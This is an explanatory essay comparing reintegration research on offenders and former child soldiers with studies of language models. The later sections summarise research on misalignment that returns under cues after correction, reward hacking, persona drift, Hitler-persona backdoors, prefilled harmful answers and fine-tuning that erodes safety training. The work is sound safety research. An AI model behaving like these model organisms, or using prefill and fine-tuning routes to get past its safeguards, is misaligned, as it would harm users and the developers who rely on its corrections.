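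Another doubt is that part of the difference between foster homes and group homes may come from harm done by the group homes, where delinquent boys live together and can encourage one another to offend. This doesn't affect a judge's choice between the two, but it matters for the theory, because the Oregon trials would then be evidence about the effects of delinquent peers as much as about the effects of good parents.

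The English evaluation was a better test of whether the gain lasts. *Intensive fostering* (Biehal, Ellison and Sinclair, 2011) studied 47 young offenders at three pilot sites. Some had been sentenced to treatment foster care, and the others were a matched group, most of whom had been sentenced to custody. One year after entering the placement, the foster care group was less likely to have been reconvicted than the comparison group was one year after release. The foster care group had also committed fewer and less serious offences. One year after that group left their foster homes, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

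The first-year result overstates the benefit of foster care, because the foster care group spent much of that year under close supervision while the comparison group was already free. It is fairer to say that the placement kept young people out of trouble while they were in it. With only 47 people, a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't rule out a modest lasting benefit. The sentences were also not assigned at random, although the groups had similar criminal histories.

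Biehal and her colleagues suggest that the change of environment on entering and leaving the placement may explain both results. The surroundings view predicts this pattern. The longer-lasting benefit in Oregon seems to contradict it, but the two years there included the placement, and the treatment's inventors ran the trials. A later English study of teenagers in public care found that treatment foster care helped only those with high levels of antisocial behaviour, so differences in who took part may also matter.

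### Former child soldiers in Sierra Leone

A young offender goes home from treatment foster care to a family that may not be able to cope. After a civil war, whole villages have to take back young people who may have killed their neighbours. Sierra Leone's war lasted from 1991 to 2002, and armed groups on several sides used children. *The intergenerational impact of war on mental health and psychosocial wellbeing* reports that former child soldiers often return to stigma and to families and communities that don't accept them.

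Theresa Betancourt, an American public health researcher, began following young people in Sierra Leone in 2002. In *Sierra Leone's Former Child Soldiers* (2010), she and her colleagues reported on 156 of them after two years. Where community acceptance improved, the young people became less depressed, more confident and more inclined to help others, regardless of how much violence they had been through. Those who had wounded or killed people grew more hostile. In a related paper from the same year, discrimination after the war largely explained this increase in hostility. *Stigmatization Is Associated With Increased PTSD Risk After Traumatic Stress* cites the same research as evidence linking perceived stigma to anxiety, hostility and depression.

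In 2020 Betancourt's group published results from interviews with former child soldiers some 15 years after the war. Most had found growing acceptance, but a minority still faced high stigma and had little support from family or neighbours. This minority was about twice as likely as those who had been well accepted from the beginning to have high levels of anxiety and depression, and over four times as likely to have been in trouble with the police. People who faced a good deal of stigma at first but later gained acceptance did about as well as those who had been accepted all along.

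All of this evidence is correlational. The villagers may have been slow to accept the young men who frightened them most, and may have been right about which of them would cause trouble. Following people over time helps, since it shows that acceptance and behaviour changed together, but it can't show which changed first when the interviews are several years apart. *When reintegration fails*, a survey of 129 former fighters and 929 other people in eastern Congo, attributes the former fighters' continuing violence to stigma, but their neighbours may also have shunned them because they were still violent. The former fighters also differed from the others in ways that could matter, such as their rate of post-traumatic stress disorder (47%, compared with 26%).

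One experiment tested whether outsiders can increase acceptance. Cilliers, Dube and Siddiqi (2016) studied a programme in Sierra Leone that holds village ceremonies where victims describe what happened to them and perpetrators ask for forgiveness. The programme went to a random half of 200 villages. Almost three years later, people in those villages forgave more and had stronger ties to one another than people in the other villages, but they also suffered more depression, anxiety and trauma. The trial did not test whether former fighters who were forgiven became less likely to return to violence.

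### Circles of Support and Accountability

Sex offenders are probably the people a community is least willing to take back. In 1994 a man with a long history of abusing children left a Canadian prison without supervision, and volunteers agreed to support him. Their arrangement became a programme called Circles of Support and Accountability, in which four to six trained volunteers meet regularly with a released offender, known as the core member. They help him find housing, work and hobbies, and they challenge him if he seems to be moving towards another offence. The volunteers provide the friends and watchful neighbours that he lacks, according to Sampson and Laub's theory.

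*Circles of Support & Accountability* (2009), an early study by Wilson, Cortoni and McWhinnie, compared 44 high-risk men in Canadian Circles with 44 matched men outside them. Over about three years, sexual reoffending was 83% lower among the men in Circles. But joining is voluntary, and the men who agree may be the ones who most want to stop.

A trial in Minnesota dealt with this problem by assigning men to Circles at random. The Minnesota Department of Corrections (2012) first reported on 62 men, half of them in Circles, and found reductions on three of five measures of reoffending. Only one of the 62, a man in the control group, had been arrested for a new sex offence, so the trial could not yet show whether Circles achieved their main aim of preventing such offences. The final results cover 100 men. Grant Duwe, the department's research director, reports in *Can Circles of Support and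 Accountability (CoSA) Significantly Reduce Sexual Recidivism?* (2018) that Circles reduced the risk of arrest for a new sex offence by 88% and the measures of general reoffending by 49–57%.

With 50 men in each group, such a percentage depends on very few arrests. If eight men in the control group had been arrested for a sex offence, for example, an 88% reduction would mean about one arrest in the Circles group, and two or three more arrests there would change the estimate greatly. The figures for general reoffending are a little more reliable, because more men commit other offences. The College of Policing's *Circles of support and accountability for sex offenders* describes the wider research as weak. Of the 15 studies in the review it assesses, 11 had no control group and only one was randomised.

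In July 2026 a much larger study found no benefit. The Ministry of Justice's *Evaluating Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) in England and Wales* (2026) compared 533 men who joined Circles between 2005 and 2020 with tens of thousands of similar men who did not. Over five years, 33% of the men in Circles and 32% of the comparison group committed another sexual offence, while 38% and 37% committed another offence of any kind. Men who completed the programme did no better.

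The Ministry warns that a non-significant result doesn't prove that Circles fail, and the study could have missed a small benefit. Its margin of error runs from three fewer sexual reoffenders in every 100 men to five more, so the largest reduction within that range is only about a tenth. Coordinators may have picked men who were at higher risk than the records showed, which would hide some of the benefit, but not an effect as large as the Canadian one. If Circles had cut reoffending by 83% and a third of the men still reoffended, about 194% of them would have reoffended without a Circle, which is impossible. Even a reduction by half would require the men in Circles to have been twice as likely to reoffend as the men they were matched with.

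The studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. The English measure includes possession of indecent images and breaches of court orders, which volunteers may notice and report. The Canadian men were released with no official supervision, so Circles met a need that may not exist in England. The English study does suggest that Circles didn't merely postpone reoffending until the volunteers had gone. The men in Circles who reoffended did so after 546 days on average, compared with 582 days in the comparison group, although the difference could be due to chance. The randomised trial is a reason to keep testing Circles, but the English results make its 88% very hard to believe as a general estimate.

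### Mentors

A mentor is an adult from outside a young person's family who regularly spends time with him, usually one to one. *The effects of youth mentoring programs*, a meta-analysis by Raposa and colleagues (2019), pooled 70 studies of 25,286 young people, whose average age was 12. The average benefit was about 0.21 standard deviations, so about 58% of the mentored children did better than the average child without a mentor. The paper calls this effect moderate for a prevention programme. Only some of the studies were randomised. Most of the children had no criminal record, so the result is better evidence about preventing trouble than about preventing a return to it.

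It is uncertain whether the relationship itself produces the benefit. In a follow-up analysis of 48 studies, programmes in which the mentor also taught skills suited to the child's problem had more than twice the effect of those that offered friendship alone. A friendly adult may help mainly because a child will practise controlling his temper with someone he likes.

The longest follow-up of a randomised programme is discouraging. The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in the late 1930s, matched similar boys in pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. Counsellors visited the roughly 250 chosen boys for an average of about five years, helping them and their families with whatever they needed. Joan McCord traced the men from both groups 30 years later. Many of the treated men remembered their counsellors fondly, but the treated men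 as a group were as likely as the others to have been convicted of a crime, more likely to have committed a second one, and more likely to show signs of alcoholism.

McCord and her colleagues later found that the harm was concentrated among boys the programme had sent to summer camp more than once. They suspected that the boys had encouraged one another's bad behaviour there, which agrees with the Oregon findings on delinquent peers. The coin toss decided who entered the programme but not who went to camp, so the boys who went repeatedly may already have differed from the rest.

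Mentoring can also do harm if it ends too soon. Grossman and Rhodes (2002) studied children in Big Brothers Big Sisters, an American programme that had reduced first-time drug use in a randomised trial. Children whose match with a mentor lasted at least a year gained most, while those whose match ended within three months lost confidence in themselves and in their schoolwork. Children who had suffered abuse were among the most likely to lose their mentor early, so mentors may have been leaving children who were already getting worse. Grossman and Rhodes tried to correct for this statistically, but the length of a match was not random. If several adults have already abandoned a child, the risk is still a good reason not to assign a volunteer who can promise only one term.

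Many foster children find a mentor on their own, such as a teacher, a coach or a friend's mother. Ahrens and colleagues (2008) used a national American survey to compare 160 former foster children who had had a lasting mentor like this with 150 who had not. As young adults, the mentored group had less than half the odds of having hurt someone in a fight in the past year, and were also less likely to have thought about suicide. These relationships had lasted at least two years, much longer than many matches arranged by a programme. But a teacher is more likely to befriend a teenager who is polite and turns up, and such a teenager would probably get into fewer fights even without a mentor.

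## Do corrected models revert when old cues or a new persona appear?

A researcher can easily compare how a language model behaves under two different prompts by asking it the same question hundreds of times with each. No conversation affects the next, so if the answers differ by more than chance, the prompts must be the reason. Nobody can make the same comparison for a teenager, to find out how they would have behaved both with a mentor and without one.

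A prompt may make a corrected model revert by bringing back old cues or by drawing it into a different character.

### Testing with and without the old cues

After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, about 20% of its answers to a set of ordinary questions were misaligned. The figure rose to 65% when the questions looked like programming tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues asked whether this sensitivity to cues persists after the usual corrections.

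Their standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly or what the model would do as ruler of the world. A model answers each question 100 times. GPT-4o scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and a coherent answer that scores below 30 counts as misaligned. The researchers then repeat the questions with a cue. For models trained on insecure code, the cue is usually a system prompt (an instruction that a developer places before the conversation) telling the model to write its answer inside a short Python template. The questions still have nothing to do with programming.

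Betley's group picked these eight questions because they produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the misalignment rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, compared with 20% on these eight. Scores on the eight are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use. They are still good evidence about the effect of cues, since the questions are the same with and without a cue.

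Dubiński and colleagues examined three repairs: diluting the bad data with good data, training the model on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting (training on the bad data under a prompt that asks for bad behaviour). The table gives a typical result for each.

| Repair | Model and bad data | Misaligned on standard questions | Misaligned when a cue returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution to 20% bad data | GPT-4o, insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
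| Dilution to 20% bad data | GPT-4.1, insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Later training on 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o, insecure code | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompting | GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 0% | 10.4% |

Only the later training is strictly a correction, because it starts with a model that is already misaligned. Dilution and inoculation are meant to prevent misalignment. All three can produce a model that passes the standard test but fails it when a cue is added.

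### Diluting the bad data

Mixing 10% harmless chats into training data that was otherwise insecure code was enough to make GPT-4o look safe. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but with the coding prompt the rate was 25.0%. Cutting the share of insecure code to 20% lowered the rate with the coding prompt only to 22.3%, and some misalignment remained when the share was 5%.

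Some odd results don't show up in the average. On a question about what the model would wish for, GPT-4o's cued misalignment was higher at some middle proportions of bad data than at the highest ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained extra copies to check this, and the pattern didn't seem to be due to chance. Removing half of the bad data may therefore make some answers worse.

Another experiment used 6,000 recipes, in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, and when the user asked about making quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The model matched the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so a general quality check would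 not have revealed the fault.

The paper's main text reports no misalignment on ordinary questions at any proportion of poisonous recipes, but its appendix reports some in GPT-4.1 even at 10%.

The researchers attribute this to two effects of training on bad data. The training changes how the model behaves in general, and it also teaches the model to behave badly in a particular setting. Good data from other settings reverses the general change but may not affect what the model learned to do in that setting. *ContextLift* (2026) describes this as a spurious correlation. Generic safety data contain no requests like those in the bad data, so the model can fit all its training data by giving bad answers only to requests that resemble those.

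This resembles Bouton's account of extinction, in which what an animal learns second depends on the setting. But the diluted models learned good and bad conduct at the same time, and the bad conduct still depended on its setting. The order of learning therefore can't be the whole explanation in models.

### Chat training and the ABA design

Dubiński and colleagues' experiment on later training is the closest to the animal research. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code until it was misaligned, then trained it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chats with good answers from GPT-4.1. In terms of the ABA experiments on renewal in rats, the insecure code is setting A, the chats are setting B, and a question in the Python template is a partial return to A.

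After 10,000 chats, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times its rate without it. The original GPT-4o, before any fine-tuning, scored 0%. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and with a different collection of chats. It also appeared in the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, even after about 43,000 chats. As in the rats, the correction worked best in the setting where it took place.

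The effect in GPT-4o was smaller in absolute terms than in Bouton's rats. The rats also responded more than ten times as often in the old chamber, but they were pressing the lever a good deal. The three copies of GPT-4o gave at most 2,400 answers in each condition, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers with the cues, compared with about one on the standard test. Those ten came mainly from two of the eight questions. Models that had learned from diluted data gave misaligned answers to more than a fifth of cued questions. The paper's summary correctly emphasises that later training doesn't eliminate conditional misalignment, but the training did remove nearly all of it, and extinction in rats is seldom that complete.

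The comparison is also loose in other ways. A rat goes on learning during the test, and may be hungrier or more rested than the day before, whereas the model's weights don't change between tests. The model's reversion therefore can't be relearning. It can't be spontaneous recovery either, because stored weights don't change with time. The rat also goes back to the lever it used to press, but the model had learned to write flawed code, and what returned was bad advice about other subjects.

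An ABA experiment needs a comparison group that goes through extinction in the original setting. The equivalent here is a model corrected with secure code and then given the same cued test. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a model corrected with health advice still wrote more insecure code than one corrected with secure code. This suggests that a developer should correct a model on the kind of task where it went wrong, if she knows what it was.

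### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer who must train a model on some bad data adds an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad answers, training should have less effect on how the model behaves without it.

In the same research, GPT-4.1 was trained on obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, always under a system prompt that asked for such answers. With no system prompt, none of its answers to the eight standard questions were misaligned, but with the training prompt restored, 10.4% were. The researchers then tried a harmless prompt asking for "obvious answers", which means nearly the opposite but shares some of the wording, and 2.4% were misaligned. A developer might write such a prompt without knowing that it resembled anything in the training data.

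A larger version of the experiment makes it unlikely that a model told to answer wrongly is only obeying when it gives bad advice. The inoculation prompt in that version asked for wrong answers to trivia and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. The original GPT-4.1 showed almost no misalignment under this prompt. After training on wrong answers written by another model, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the same prompt.

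Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a prompt that described the model as malicious and evil. After this training, prompts that described the model as truth-seeking or as direct and honest raised its misalignment. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code, so the prompts alone did not cause the increase.

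Their most extreme result came from training data in which 90 answers, all in a distinctive format and hidden among 3,000 harmless ones, matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, models asked for their name in that format said they were Hitler 31% of the time. With inoculation, most of the models almost never did, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt. Some models also reverted under a prompt that told them to avoid unexpected characters.

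In one of the paper's examples, a prompt telling the model to be funny when playing a role brought back the Hitler persona in some inoculated models. But the same prompt raised the persona's rate from 31% to 69% in models without inoculation, so its effect doesn't come from inoculation alone. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another inoculation prompt, only that prompt and close paraphrases of it worked as cues. The range of cues that can bring the behaviour back seems to depend on how the developer words the inoculation prompt.

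Betley's group found earlier that models stayed aligned if the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a good reason, such as teaching a class. They took this to mean that flawed code does harm only when it implies bad intentions. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions into a classroom setting, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned. The figure for GPT-4o was 0.3%, so the original conclusion still holds fairly well for that model.

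Inoculation can also affect behaviour that a developer wants to keep. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites work by Riché and Warncke in which training under a fixed prompt made both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of the prompt. Removing the prompt afterwards could then weaken the wanted traits as well as the unwanted ones.

### Why some prompts work as cues

Similar wording is an unreliable guide to which harmless prompts will bring back bad behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with similarity in the model's hidden states.

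The researchers trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt as the inoculation. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The second figure partly reflects instruction-following, since that prompt explicitly calls for malice. The researchers also tried many other prompts. For every prompt, they recorded the model's activations just before it began each answer and measured how closely these resembled its activations during inoculated training.

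Prompts with more similar activations generally produced more misalignment. The two rankings had an agreement of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. When a separate language model measured the similarity of wording and meaning instead, the agreement was lower, at 0.67 in the smaller model and 0.51 in the larger one.

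The two measures differed more in a second experiment. The models learned to answer in capital letters under a prompt that asked for capitals, and the researchers then looked for other prompts that brought the capitals back. Similarity to the training prompt in activations predicted this very well (0.90 and 0.92), while similarity in wording did slightly worse than chance (−0.24 and −0.19). One likely reason is that a prompt forbidding capitals is worded much like one demanding them.

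These are correlations, and Kwon and colleagues didn't alter the activations to see whether the behaviour changed. Their method also requires knowing the inoculation prompt, so it could help a developer who used inoculation deliberately, but not one who doesn't know her data contains a few hundred bad examples.

### Anthropic's evidence from more realistic training

All of these experiments are small and use deliberately bad data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found something similar in training closer to what it does in practice. Its paper, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025), describes models that learned reward hacking, which means earning a high score on a task without doing it properly. For example, a model might write a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. The models also became misaligned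 in other ways.

According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic then gave the models safety training on prompts that resembled ordinary chats, and their misalignment on chat tests fell to zero. But up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which a model uses tools such as a code editor to do a job in several steps. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. The 70% is the worst case, not an average, but it is far more serious than GPT-4o's ten bad answers. It is also more worrying in practice, because an agent can act on a bad disposition and is not limited, as a chatbot is, to giving bad advice.

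The same paper reports much more encouraging results for inoculation, which involved telling the models during training that reward hacking was acceptable. This reduced misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has started using the method in training Claude.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic measured its 75–90% figure without the inoculation prompt, and Dubiński's inoculated models also did well in tests like that. The figure doesn't show how Anthropic's models would behave if the prompt were restored. Dubiński and colleagues note this limitation, but they also think Anthropic's training leaves less conditional misalignment behind, for three reasons.

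One difference is that Anthropic's models learned from their own answers, while most of Dubiński's learned from text written by another model. To test whether this matters, the researchers trained several models both ways on wrong trivia answers. The table shows how often each model's answers were misaligned when the inoculation prompt returned.

| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
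|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Training on their own answers helped DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-4.1 somewhat and Qwen hardly at all. When GPT-4.1 was trained on insecure code it had written for users who said it was for a class, its conditional misalignment disappeared. Anthropic's work offers some support too. When its researchers rewrote old episodes to include permission to hack and then trained a model on them, misalignment came back, especially on agentic tasks.

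Another reason is that Anthropic's models wrote out their reasoning during training. If a model writes that the user wants a wrong answer and then gives one, the reasoning provides an innocent explanation, much as the inoculation prompt does. DeepSeek's misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% in the original experiment to 3.1% after training on answers with written reasoning. But training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted lowered it to 6.3%, so most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps the format of the answers. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning did not help.

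The last reason is that reward hacking may be less wicked than writing insecure code or posing as Hitler, so a model is less likely to associate it with other kinds of harm. Dubiński and colleagues support this by ranking their results. Models said they were Hitler nearly 100% of the time, gave up to 31% misaligned answers after training on insecure code, and 11.6% after training on wrong trivia. The ranking is not convincing, because the first figure measures what a model calls itself, while the other two measure misaligned answers. On the standard questions, the Hitler models were misaligned 13% of the time under the inoculation prompt, less than the models trained on insecure code.

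Unlike Anthropic's experiments, none of Dubiński's used reinforcement learning, so this way of reconciling the results is still a set of reasonable guesses. Anthropic could test it by restoring the inoculation prompt and repeating its evaluations.

The results also may not apply to every model, because a cue has little misalignment to bring back in a model that never became broadly misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, both very large, became misaligned consistently. Kwon's experiments show, however, that smaller models do become misaligned after training on other kinds of bad data.

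### Measuring drift from the assistant persona

A user can also change a model's behaviour by drawing it into another character, without any cue from bad training data. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how far this shift has gone in three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first had each model answer the same 240 questions as each of 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and also as its usual self. They recorded the model's activations as it wrote and averaged them into one list of numbers for each character. They then subtracted the average for all the characters from the average for the ordinary assistant, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations that they call the Assistant Axis. The further a later reply lies along this direction,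 the more the model is acting as its usual self. They call movement the other way over a conversation persona drift.

To test whether the axis affects the models' behavior, the researchers pushed the activations along it. Pushing away from the assistant end made the models more likely to adopt another identity. When told to act as an economist, Qwen normally still identified itself as a language model made by Alibaba, but after the push it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Strong pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to give harmful answers to users who had assigned them a harmful character.

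The axis seems to form before a model is trained as an assistant. In models that had only been pretrained, the same direction favoured helpful human characters such as therapists and consultants. This fits Wang and colleagues' idea that later training strengthens characters a model has already learned to imitate. The axis may not be the only such direction, though. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar one and treats it only as a measuring scale.

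### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues tested three models in conversations with simulated users, who were played by three other language models. There were 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each. All three tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when the user wanted help with programming or writing. They moved much further away when the user was in emotional distress, or wanted to discuss the nature of AI and whether the model was conscious, although the simulated users weren't trying to make them misbehave.

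The models generally moved away when a user confided something painful, pressed them to describe their inner experience, or asked for creative writing in a particular voice. Technical questions, editing and tasks with a clear end kept them in place.

A model's position on the axis seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on how far the model has already drifted. The content of a user's message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. Some of this may only reflect the subject, since most messages in a conversation about grief resemble one another. More direct evidence comes from a single conversation, in which the user began by telling Qwen to play a criminal and it answered several unethical requests. Then the user asked for some ordinary explanations, and Qwen's replies moved back into the normal range. It refused the next harmful request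 in half of the repeated runs.

This is much more like a lapse than a relapse, since ordinary work brought the assistant persona back.

Other studies suggest that length matters too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when an older model, Llama 2 70B, talked to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026) examines drift in long programming sessions, so a clear task may not protect a model indefinitely. Its remedy is a short exchange that reminds the model that it is an AI assistant and shows it the required format once. On four kinds of formatting task, this raised the rate at which the model followed instructions by 8.1 percentage points. An exchange of the same shape that didn't mention identity worked as well, so the reminder made no difference on these tasks.

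### How drift leads to harm

When a model leaves the assistant persona, the danger seems to depend on which character takes its place. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a role and an innocent question, then a harmful request. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the model complied, with moderate correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also made a large difference. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, so the assistant persona seems to act as a protection.

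Some conversations went badly even when the model had no assigned role. Qwen promised to be a constant companion to a simulated user who described growing isolation, and did not suggest talking to anyone else. In another conversation, Llama came to encourage a simulated user who was hinting at suicide. These are individual cases with simulated users, so they don't show how often this happens to real people.

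### What activation capping achieves

Since the axis can be measured while a model is writing, a developer can also stop the model from moving too far along it. Lu and colleagues call their method activation capping. At certain layers, it changes the activations according to the rule

h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is how far h extends along the axis, and τ is the lowest value allowed. Suppose τ is 5. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 7, the minimum of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If ⟨h, v⟩ is 3, the minimum of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2 units of v and raises ⟨h, v⟩ to 5. The researchers set τ at about the average for the ordinary assistant. They applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, at every step of the answer.

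The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that assign the model a harmful character and then ask for something harmful. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% and did not lower the models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, following instructions and emotional understanding. When the researchers replayed the conversations with distressed users, the capped models still offered sympathy but also suggested contact with other people.

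Without capping, prompts of this kind drew harmful answers between 65% and 89% of the time, depending on the model, so after a 60% cut roughly a quarter to a third of them would still do so. The 60% figure is also probably a little optimistic, because the researchers tried many settings and reported the one that did best on these tests. They tested only three models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and none that writes out its reasoning before answering.

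Capping leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it also isn't a correction in the sense used for the other methods. It is more like buprenorphine, which protects a patient for as long as he takes it. The other characters remain in the model, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave the capping out.

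## Does later training undo a correction?

Activation capping protects a model only while a developer keeps the capping on. A correction stored in the weights may not last either, because further training changes the same weights.

Researchers test whether a correction lasts by training the corrected model further and checking whether the old behaviour returns, a method called reactivation. The further training may repeat the bad data that caused the behaviour or use unrelated data. In 2024, researchers proposed two explanations for why a correction might be easy to undo.

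### Safety training and the first few words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Once a model has written "I cannot", the rest of a refusal follows almost automatically, so there is little for training to change in the later tokens.

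The researchers studied two chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of Google's Gemma, and their base models, which had been pretrained but not safety trained. Given 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training.

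To see where the chat and base models differed, they went through harmful answers token by token and calculated a standard measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ p(w) · log [p(w) / q(w)]

Here p(w) is the probability the chat model gives to w as the k-th token, after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. q(w) is the same probability for the base model, and the sum is over all possible tokens. Suppose an answer can begin only with "I" or "Sure". If the chat model gives them 99% and 1% and the base model gives them 20% and 80%, D is about 1.5 at the first token. If both models give the same probabilities ten tokens later, D is 0 there. Both chat models showed roughly this pattern, with large differences in the first few tokens and small ones afterwards.

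The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring the probability of the whole answer close to zero by lowering only the first token's probability, but then anything that raises the first token's probability makes the harmful answer more likely again. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the Llama chat model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

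Later training can undo a correction. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 76.4% after four updates to the weights and 87.9% after six. The probabilities of the first few tokens of its answers changed most. When the fine-tuning limited how much the probabilities of the first five tokens could change, the same 100 examples raised the rate only to 4.6%, which supports the explanation that fine-tuning undoes the correction largely by changing those early tokens.

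Harmless training also did some damage. Learning to summarise conversations raised the Llama model's rate to 23.4%, and learning to write database queries raised it to 15.4%. Gemma stayed below 3% after the same training, although 100 harmful examples corrupted it almost as badly as they did Llama. Both models were shallow by the researchers' measure, so shallowness alone can't explain why harmless training affected only one of them.

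Later work has generally accepted the finding and added to it. *ShallowDefend* (2026) treats it as established for ordinary safety training but shows that other training can produce a different pattern. Its model assesses a request before deciding whether to answer, and the training changes the whole assessment, especially the part near the decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) examined activations instead of words. It inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The later the marker was inserted, the more clearly the activations there separated harmful answers from harmless ones. Safety training may therefore have only a shallow effect on what a model writes, even though the model's activations still differ between the two kinds of answer much further in.

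### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

The other explanation is that a model tends to spring back towards its pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data than anything that came later. Ji and colleagues called this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since the better a model predicts a text, the less space the text takes up. The compression rate of a model p on a dataset D is

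γ = H(D) / Hₚ(D)

where H(D) is the entropy of the data, the smallest number of bits that any method could use to store them, and Hₚ(D) is the number of bits needed with the model's predictions. If a text needs at least 2 bits per token and the model uses 2.5, γ is 0.8. A perfect model would score 1.

Now suppose a developer aligns a model p₀ on one dataset, and someone then trains the aligned model on a second, much smaller dataset, which gives p₀′. The model is elastic if some simple training of this kind can bring it back close to where it started:

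ρ(p₀′, p₀) ≤ ε

Here ρ is the distance between two models, measured by their compression rates, and ε is a small tolerance. In other words, a small amount of later training undoes much of the correction.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory, predicts that a pretrained model will resist alignment at first and that an aligned model will rebound toward its pretrained state when later training disturbs it. The most thoroughly aligned models should rebound fastest because they have moved furthest from that state, like a spring that has been stretched further. Larger models should also rebound more strongly, losing their alignment quickly at first and more slowly later.

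The speed with which 100 examples corrupted Llama fits the general idea of elasticity. But the theory predicts a return to the pretrained state, which may not include the earlier fault. If a model learned to misbehave from a few thousand examples, the fault and its correction are both small compared with pretraining, and harmless training should wear away both. Elasticity therefore explains why ordinary safety training is fragile better than it explains why a model would relapse into a fault it acquired late.

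### Two models trained to misbehave

The most direct evidence on relapse comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They gave models a fault, corrected it in several ways, and then trained the corrected models again. Researchers call models that they deliberately give a fault in order to study it "model organisms". He, Jiang and colleagues made two kinds from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, and also made the first kind from a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

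The narrow organism cheats on multiple-choice questions, but only when it sees a hint. A question might come with a note that a senior MIT researcher answered E, when the right answer is D. The researchers trained the model on 2,000 questions, four-fifths of them with a hint pointing to a wrong option and a worked answer that followed it. They then took the questions the model gets right without a hint and measured how often it switches to the planted wrong answer when the hint is there. This exploit rate was 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and 71.9% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 26.1% and 19.8% for the original models.

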